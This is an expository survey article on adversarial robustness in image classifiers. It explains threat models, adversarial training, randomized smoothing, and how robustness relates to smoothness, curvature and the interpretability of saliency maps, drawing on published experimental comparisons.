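# Adversarial robustness and the smoothness of gradients and attributions

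## Adversarial examples, input gradients and decision boundaries

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause an error. Most image-classifying neural networks have very little of it. An attacker can make them misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Since about 2017, researchers have known how to train networks that resist such changes reasonably well, though these networks are somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

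The difference between more and less robust networks is visible in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a dog beside two such maps. The map from the less robust network has no clear structure and barely relates to the photograph, while parts of the dog are visible in the map from the more robust one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this contrast and called it one of the unexpected benefits of robust training.

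Why would training a network against tiny changes to its inputs alter how its saliency maps look? Can one infer from a clean saliency map that a network is robust? The answers depend on what "robust", "smooth" and "interpretable" mean, and different papers use these words for different properties.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a deep network's prediction arbitrarily. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had a different number of layers or were trained on different images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and an altered copy,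 which looks identical to a person but gets a different label.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A *threat model* is the set of changes that an attacker may make, and it usually contains every change δ whose size is at most some number ε. Researchers mostly measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 limit of ε = 1.0, in units of the full pixel range, lets an attacker change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

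Robustness is always relative to a particular kind of perturbation. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that training a network against one kind may leave it vulnerable to others.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. This measurement can overestimate worst-case accuracy but not underestimate it, because nobody can compute the best possible attack for large networks in general. Robust accuracy is much lower than accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The standard network correctly classified 90.9% of unaltered images and 4.8% of attacked ones. The robustly trained network correctly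 classified 80.5% and 54.3%, respectively.

### Training and smoothing

The usual route to robustness is *adversarial training*, which means training on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

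Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and E for the average over the data. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the allowed change to x that increases the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes.

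The inner problem cannot be solved exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximations that follow the gradient of the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss's derivative for that pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. To check whether PGD was missing much worse points, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks come near the worst case, though the experiment cannot rule out an isolated bad point that gradients do not lead to. Against the strongest attacks in their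 tests, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

*Randomized smoothing* provides a guarantee where adversarial training provides a test result. It starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify x, one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that f returns the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

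R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, and nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about f than those probabilities. In practice one has to estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed network was right on 67% of unaltered test images. For 49% of the test images its answer was both right and certified against every ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5.

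### Boundaries, gradients and attributions

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the *decision boundary* is where regions with different labels meet. The smallest change to an input x that alters its label takes it just across the nearest part of this boundary. Etmann and colleagues define robustness at x as its distance to the boundary. Unlike robust accuracy, this distance does not depend on a choice of ε or on the correct label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use it to distinguish "true" robustness, in which the boundary has moved away from the data, from "false" robustness, in which a defence only stops a particular attack. One cause of false robustness is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

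The *input gradient* is the vector of derivatives of a model's score or loss with respect to each input feature. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas the input gradient holds the weights fixed and varies the input. For a digit image of 784 pixels, it contains 784 numbers. The PGD attack follows the input gradient of the loss, and a basic saliency map displays the input gradient of the loss or of a class score.

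An *attribution* scores how much each input feature mattered to a prediction. The simplest is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) argues for it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight shows that pixel's importance. A deep network's class score is nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. The paper's saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the channels.

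The plain gradient can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. This function rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat from there on. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

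IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along half the path and 0 along the rest, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. Integrated gradients always add up to this change, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

*SmoothGrad* addresses noise in saliency maps instead. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) followed the derivative for a single pixel while moving an image a very short way in a random direction. The derivative swung widely, even though the first and last images looked the same and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The researchers concluded that a local average of the derivative would be more meaningful than its value at any one point. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes the saliency map, repeats this some 50 times and averages the maps.

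Randomized smoothing and SmoothGrad are easy to confuse because both average over Gaussian noise. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's decisions to produce a different classifier, while SmoothGrad averages only the gradients, so the original classifier remains just as vulnerable.

### Senses of "smooth" and "interpretable"

Papers on this subject call a model or its gradient smooth in three senses:

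- *small gradient*: the output changes slowly as the input changes;
- *low curvature*: the gradient itself changes slowly as the input changes;
- *clean map*: the saliency map looks coherent and free of noise to a person.

A small gradient, low curvature and a clean gradient map do not imply one another. The function 10x has a steep gradient but no curvature. The function 0.0001 · sin(100x) has a gradient that never exceeds 0.01, but its curvature reaches 1, and the gradient changes sign about every 0.03 units. A clean map doesn't show how large the gradient is, because drawing the map discards that information. Tsipras and colleagues clipped the gradients of colour images at three standard deviations and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying every derivative by a thousand would have produced the same picture. SmoothGrad can also turn a noisy map into a clean one without changing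 the model.

"Interpretable" covers at least four properties. An attribution is *sparse* if it concentrates on few features. Bhusal and colleagues measure this with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A gradient is *perceptually aligned* if following it changes the image in ways that people associate with the target class. People usually judge this by eye, but *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses a numerical proxy, the visual similarity between a model's gradient and an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable.

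An attribution is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what the model uses, and this is the hardest property to check. A common test alters the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered images may be unlike any in the training data, so the score might fall for that reason alone. Smilkov and colleagues concede that pixels scattered seemingly at random could be central to a network's decision, in which case a noisy map would be more faithful than a clean one.

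Finally, an attribution is *stable* if similar inputs receive similar attributions. Stability is a kind of robustness, but of the explanation and not of the prediction. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function, Bhusal and colleagues show what controls it. The input gradient is H′(w·x) · w. Between two inputs x and x′ only the factor H′ varies, and it varies no faster than the second derivative H″ permits. The gradient therefore changes by at most

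max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Low curvature makes the explanation stable. The bound does not depend on the distance from x to the decision boundary, so a small perturbation can change the prediction while barely changing the explanation. An explanation can also change while the predicted class stays the same.

### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier the link between gradient and robustness is exact. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The input gradient is w at every point. To reach the boundary, a change δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of given size can achieve: |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖ in the dual norm times ‖δ‖. Hence

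distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

and some δ always attains this minimum. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, set out the proof. The dual norm depends on how the threat model measures changes. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. If the attacker's limit is in ℓ∞, the formula uses the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, as *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) spells out.

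For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The ℓ2 norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the shortest path goes directly against the gradient to (0.8, −0.6). The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 10/7, about 1.43. The best ℓ∞ attack lowers both coordinates by 1.43, even though one weight is larger than the other.

Doubling w doubles both the gradient and the score but leaves the boundary where it was. A small gradient therefore indicates robustness only if it is small relative to the score. A stable explanation does not guarantee robustness either. At (0.02, 0.01) the gradient is still (3, 4), but the ℓ2 distance to the boundary has shrunk to 0.02.

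Randomized smoothing gives the same distance as the formula in this case. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the classifier's output at (2, 1) stays the same with probability Φ(2/σ), so the certified radius is σ · (2/σ) = 2, the true distance, for any σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius equals the true distance for every two-class linear classifier.

The formula also shows why images are easy to attack. Suppose a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits gives every pixel a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an image scores 1. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so an ℓ∞ attacker can bring the score to 0 by changing each pixel by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These small changes add up because each one moves the score in the same direction. The effects of random noise on the score partly cancel, so a random change of a given ℓ2 length typically moves the score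 only about 1/28 as far as the worst change of that length.

With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the winning class's score and the rival's, divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. The nearest rival determines the distance to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) computes the smallest perturbation that changes such a classifier's prediction by projecting the input onto the nearest of these boundaries. A saliency map usually shows only the winning class's gradient, which may point in a different direction from the difference between the gradients, as Etmann and colleagues note.

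### Why a deep network needs more than the gradient

In a deep network, the gradient changes between the input and the boundary, so the linear formula can be badly wrong. For example, a classifier could use the one-variable function with the flat stretch, choosing one class when f(x) exceeds ½ and the other when it does not. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula puts the boundary infinitely far away, but the boundary is at x = 0.5, a distance of 1.5.

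Networks built from ReLU units divide the input space into many small regions with flat sides. Inside each region the network is exactly linear apart from a constant, so the gradient is constant there and jumps at the edge. Croce and colleagues compare two distances from an input x: the distance to the edge of its region, and the distance to the decision boundary according to the region's linear formula. If the formula's boundary is nearer than the edge, its distance is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that no change smaller than the distance to the edge alters the prediction. For normally trained networks the regions are so small that this guarantee is nearly useless. Croce and colleagues trained networks to have larger regions, and could then compute the exact minimal perturbation for up to 99% of test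 points, depending on the data set.

Researchers disagree about how much the jumps matter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, which lets many small changes add up as in the digit example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise and found that images and their fast-gradient-sign counterparts lie in different linear regions, and that the path in the adversarial direction is significantly more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result refutes the strict version, in which both images share a region, but not a looser one, because a path can cross many regions while the slope changes little overall. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe that at a scale coarser than the regions, a ReLU network behaves much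 like a smooth function, which would explain why gradient-based attacks succeed so often.

At that coarser scale one can describe the loss ℓ near x with two terms:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives, which describe the curvature. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, standard networks have high curvature in a few directions and almost none in most others, and attacks tend to succeed in the high-curvature directions.

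The linear approximation is still a useful estimate. Etmann and colleagues found it fairly realistic on ImageNet when they compared it with the perturbations that attacks found, even though the boundary usually lies outside the region where the formula is exact. Theoretical work also relies on it. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove that a certain kind of classifier has maximal local robustness, but they define local robustness through the linear function that matches the network at x, so the theorem applies to the network itself only in the region where the two match.

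A guarantee for the network would need a bound on the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of x. If the dual norm of the gradient of f never exceeds K within some ball around x, then no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can reach the boundary without leaving the ball. Cohen and colleagues note that computing the smallest such K is intractable for neural networks in general. Computing the gradient at x, which is all a plain saliency map shows, takes a single backward pass.

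## Comparisons of standard and robust classifiers

The most direct way to study the connection between robustness and gradients is to train one network normally and another adversarially on the same data, then compare them. Most of the classic comparisons were made between 2018 and 2020 with convolutional image classifiers. Later ones also cover transformers and models that connect images with text.

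### Following the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for standard and robust networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They trained some robust networks against ℓ2 attacks and others against ℓ∞ attacks, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The robust networks' gradients followed visible features such as object edges, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers judged this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

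Tsipras and colleagues also changed images by following the gradient much further than the threat model allowed. On Restricted ImageNet, they let PGD move an image up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, although the ℓ2 limit in training was 1. The result looked like the original photograph with added noise when they used a standard network, but often looked like a member of another class when they used a robust one. They took this as evidence that the robustness did not come from gradient masking, because following these gradients would eventually produce a real change of class.

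In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation to generate images. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3. To generate an image of a class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to real images of that class, drew a blurry random sample from it, and took 60 gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for the class. The randomly chosen samples in the paper are recognisable and varied, even though the classifier labels only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. They used the same approach to fill in missing patches of images and to turn horses into zebras.

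Numerical scores for these images conflict. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently, and the robust classifier scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better, and the robust classifier did much worse on it (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the scores conflict because the robust classifier's samples are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. The high Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that the images look right to people.

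A classifier trained on horses and zebras against ℓ∞ attacks did not plausibly translate zebras into horses, apparently because it had learned to associate horses with blue sky. Its gradient may well have been faithful, since it pointed to something the classifier used, but it was not perceptually aligned. Robust training does not stop a network from learning a shortcut large enough to survive the attack.

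The technique is still in use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

### Shape, texture and frequency

Gradients that trace edges suggest that robust networks depend more on shape than standard networks do, which depend heavily on texture. In one example from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a standard ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin texture as an Indian elephant.

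Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes what a network responds to. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (larger photographs in 257 categories). On each dataset they trained one standard network and nine robust networks that differed in the attack and in ε. Robust networks are usually less accurate, and lower accuracy might by itself change what a network responds to. To control for this, they also trained an "underfit" network on unaltered images, stopping at an accuracy similar to that of some robust networks.

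The SmoothGrad maps of the robust networks looked sparser and concentrated on contours, while those of the standard and underfit networks were noisier. Later work has measured this sparsity. Zhang and Zhu then tested the networks on altered images. They repainted some images in the style of a random painting, which destroys most texture but keeps the overall shape, and counted only those that a network had classified correctly before the repainting. On Caltech-256, the standard network classified 16.8% of these correctly, the underfit network 9.8%, and the robust networks between 19.8% and 22.5%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, with about 7% for both non-robust networks and 15% to 21% for the robust ones. When they instead cut images into patches and shuffled them, which keeps texture but breaks up shape, the robust networks mostly lost more accuracy than the standard one.

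"Shape bias" may be too strong a name for the Caltech-256 result, since every network failed on more than three-quarters of the repainted images. A test with filtered images showed a much larger difference between the networks, and is clearer evidence that the robust network depends on coarse structure. When Zhang and Zhu kept only the low frequencies of Caltech-256 images, the coarse variation in brightness and colour, the robust network classified 71.1% correctly and the standard network 15.8%. With only the high frequencies left, the robust network classified 3.6% correctly and the standard network 16.5%.

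The pattern also depends on the threat model. Zhang and Zhu trained some networks against attacks that warp an image slightly instead of changing its pixel values. These networks were no more robust to PGD than standard ones. Their saliency maps were also close to the standard network's, and far from the PGD-trained network's, on a measure of the distance between maps.

### Smoothed classifiers, segmentation and CLIP

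Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether randomized smoothing also produces aligned gradients. If only adversarial training did, the alignment might be a side effect of that procedure and have little to do with robustness. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, smoothed it with σ = 0.5, and repeated the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. When they modified random photographs toward random target classes, the results resembled those classes. Images made from blurry random samples also resembled the target class but often lacked global coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. With a larger σ, which makes the smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate,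 the changes tended to form a single object, while a smaller σ produced scattered features.

SmoothGrad also averages the gradient of a class score over noisy copies of the input, so the direction that Kaur and colleagues followed is both the gradient of the smoothed classifier's score and a SmoothGrad map of the underlying network, to which the smoothing guarantee does not apply. This complicates diagnosis, because someone who saw only the map could not tell which of the two classifiers was in use.

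Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, extended the comparison to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. He trained networks on a subset of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.03. Under attack, the better of his two adversarially trained networks labelled 80.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 20.5% for a standard one. Following the better network's gradients filled in missing parts of images plausibly. But its mean intersection over union, which counts every class equally so that large areas of background cannot dominate, was only 15.5% under attack and 32.2% on unaltered images, where the standard network reached 60.5%. He stopped training early because of limited computing power, so the aligned gradients appeared in a network that was neither fully trained nor very robust.

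*CLIPAG* (2023) reports that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, also acquires aligned gradients when it is trained against perturbations that reduce the similarity between an image and its caption. However, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) observes that generating realistic pictures from these gradients requires augmentation, meaning many altered views of each image, and infers that the gradient from a single view does not contain enough information.

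### Aligned gradients without much robustness

To study how robust a network must be before its gradients become readable, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of four sizes, then attacked each network with ten steps of PGD.

| Training ε | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attack of 4/255 | Accuracy, attack of 8/255 |
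|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks aligned well with the image, even at a training ε of 1/255. Large perturbations of 32/255 turned a cat into a dog and a truck into a car for these networks, but only added noise for the standard network.

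A user can tell the standard network from the other four by its saliency map, but cannot tell a network that is right 4.5% of the time under an attack of 8/255 from one that is right 47% of the time, which is the difference the user would care about. Even the weakest of the four withstood about a third of the attacks at 4/255, so the experiment leaves open whether an aligned gradient implies robustness at some very small ε. It does rule out using the look of the gradient to infer robustness at a particular ε chosen in advance.

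A noisy gradient might be more informative than a smooth one. In these comparisons, the networks trained to resist ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks had aligned gradients, except for the horse-and-zebra classifier. A noisy map from a supposedly robust image classifier would therefore be a reason to test it harder.

The benefits of aligned gradients do not grow steadily with robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks only on species names, then used them to locate birds in photographs. The standard network placed a sufficiently accurate box around the bird in 60.4% of images. The network trained with the smallest of three perturbation sizes did so in 77.9%, and the one trained with the largest in 69.9%. Zhang and Zhu's results are similar. On Caltech-256, their ℓ∞ network with a training ε of 1/255 had a robust accuracy of only 1.7%, yet it did slightly better on repainted images than the network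 with ε = 8/255, whose robust accuracy was 31.2%. *MAGIC* (2022) uses the same effect by generating images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small perturbations so that it stays accurate.

### The curvature of the loss

Pictures of gradients concern the third sense of smoothness, the clean map. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the second sense, low curvature. They took standard ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and fine-tuned each for a few epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. Comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning removes some of the accidental differences between two networks trained from scratch.

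Each eigenvalue of the Hessian H of the loss gives the curvature along one direction, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Computing the whole matrix would be expensive, and for a ReLU network the exact second derivatives of the class scores are zero almost everywhere anyway. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients a short distance apart:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

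Here z is a direction and h is a small but finite step, so the result measures how the gradient changes across a neighbourhood, which is the scale that matters to an attacker. The researchers averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 random test images. In the standard networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were far smaller. The paper plots this drop but gives no single number for it. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also became flatter, and the boundary moved further from the image.

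The networks' behaviour under attack fits these measurements. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the standard CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9% respectively. When the gradient hardly changes direction, as in the robust network, one step produces nearly as strong an attack as twenty.

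To connect curvature with robustness, the researchers approximated the loss by its gradient and Hessian. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. Under this approximation, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that changes the label satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

For c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the bound approaches the linear formula c/‖g‖ = 1 as ν approaches zero. It is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at ν = 4 and (5 − 1)/12, or about 0.33, at ν = 12, so more curvature lowers the guaranteed distance when the gradient and the loss are fixed. An upper bound has the same form but replaces ‖g‖ with the component of g along the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along that direction. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the gradient and that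 direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would give about 0.02.

All this could still mean that low curvature merely accompanies robustness. So Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to produce robustness by lowering curvature alone. Their penalty, CURE, adds the following term to the training loss:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z points along the sign of the gradient. The training minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images and never the loss on adversarial examples. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they ran 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network, a WideResNet, reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. On SVHN, under a different attack limit, the figures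 were 28.4% and 33%.

They also checked for gradient masking. A hundred steps of PGD lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, while an attack that uses the network's outputs but no gradients left it at 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, one would expect the gradient-free attack to lower the accuracy more than PGD did.

The penalty thus achieved between four-fifths and nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence among these comparisons that low curvature contributes to robustness and is not just a by-product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call low curvature the driving effect, but that is a stronger claim than the results support, because the penalty did not fully match adversarial training and it changed more than curvature. The ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, and adversarial examples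 for the penalised SVHN network began to look like digits of the other class.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers a geometric explanation of why lower curvature would make gradients more readable. When the decision boundary near an image is smooth, the gradient at the image lines up more closely with the boundary's normal vector, the direction that leads straight across it. The attribution then describes the nearby boundary more accurately. Wang and colleagues also built attributions from the normal vectors themselves. As with SmoothGrad, these gave sharper maps even for networks that were not robust.

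More recent work measures curvature in other models and defines it in other ways. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian in a ResNet-50 and in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with the aim of making their attributions stable. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply the path of a network's internal representation bends as the input image changes gradually. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training brought this curvature below that of the input images. Training for insensitivity to small shifts reduced it only slightly, networks robust to ordinary image corruptions showed no reduction, and higher accuracy did not predict a reduction. Although this is not the curvature of the loss, the comparisons suggest that adversarial training has an effect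 that other kinds of robustness lack.

### Distance to the boundary and its thickness

Robust training is supposed to move the decision boundary away from the data, and several groups have measured whether it does. The measurements rely on attacks such as DeepFool, so they give the length of the shortest perturbation found, which may exceed the true distance to the boundary. *RDI* (2025) notes that most methods based on the decision boundary still depend on generating adversarial examples.

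Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance between images and the decision boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With standard training, the boundary kept moving closer to the images, even late in training when the error was already low. Adversarial training seemed able to prevent this.

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further away in some directions than in others. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues restricted DeepFool to perturbations of a particular frequency and compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. In both networks, the boundary was closest in low-frequency directions. Adversarial training increased the distance most in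 high-frequency directions, where the standard network's boundary was already much further away than the training perturbations could reach. So adversarial training does more than push the boundary back by ε. The researchers argue that networks become insensitive to directions in which they find no useful features, and that small changes to the training images can trigger this insensitivity. The result agrees with the poor performance of Zhang and Zhu's robust network on high-frequency images.

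*Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the average distance to the decision boundary was smaller than the ε used in training. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the usual robustness tests, but the measurement can be consistent with those tests. If a network has a robust accuracy of about 45% at ε, then more than half of the test images are either misclassified without an attack or can be pushed across the boundary within that distance, so an average below ε is unsurprising.

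*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures the thickness of a decision boundary along a line from an image to an adversarial version of it. Thickness is the length of the part of the line where the difference between the probabilities of the classes predicted for the two images lies between two chosen values, 0 and 0.75 in most of the experiments. Confidence changes gradually across a thick boundary. On CIFAR-10, both thickness and accuracy on images with noise, blur and other corruptions increased from training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), to training with it, to mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. The ordinary distance to the boundary did not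 distinguish these networks.

Thickness corresponds to the first sense of smoothness, a small gradient. Yang and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with weights w, thickness is a constant divided by ‖w‖. With thresholds of 0 and 0.75, the constant is ln 7, about 1.95, so the thickness is 0.39 when ‖w‖ = 5. Doubling the weights halves the thickness to 0.19 without moving the boundary. Thickness can therefore correlate with robustness across training schemes without measuring it.

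### Comparisons with human judgements

Since 2025, several studies have used experiments on people instead of relying on researchers' own visual judgement. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that change as much as possible while a chosen response in a network stays the same. Participants recognised the images from an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 significantly better than those from a standard one. The method uses no gradients, so the difference between robust and standard networks is not confined to images of gradients.

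Robust versions of CLIP also match human judgements of similarity better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO, an image model trained without labels, against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. Without further training on similarity judgements, all of the robust models were better than the originals at predicting which of two images people find more similar to a third. This was true even on unaltered images, where robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy.

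Robust classifiers still do not fully match human categorization. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories. The four classifiers included two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. On images made to divide other models, each classifier predicted the human answers better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. Seventeen other robust models showed the same pattern. Because the images were built to provoke disagreement, the results are only weak evidence about typical photographs. They do show that robust networks that agree on most photographs can have learned different categories.

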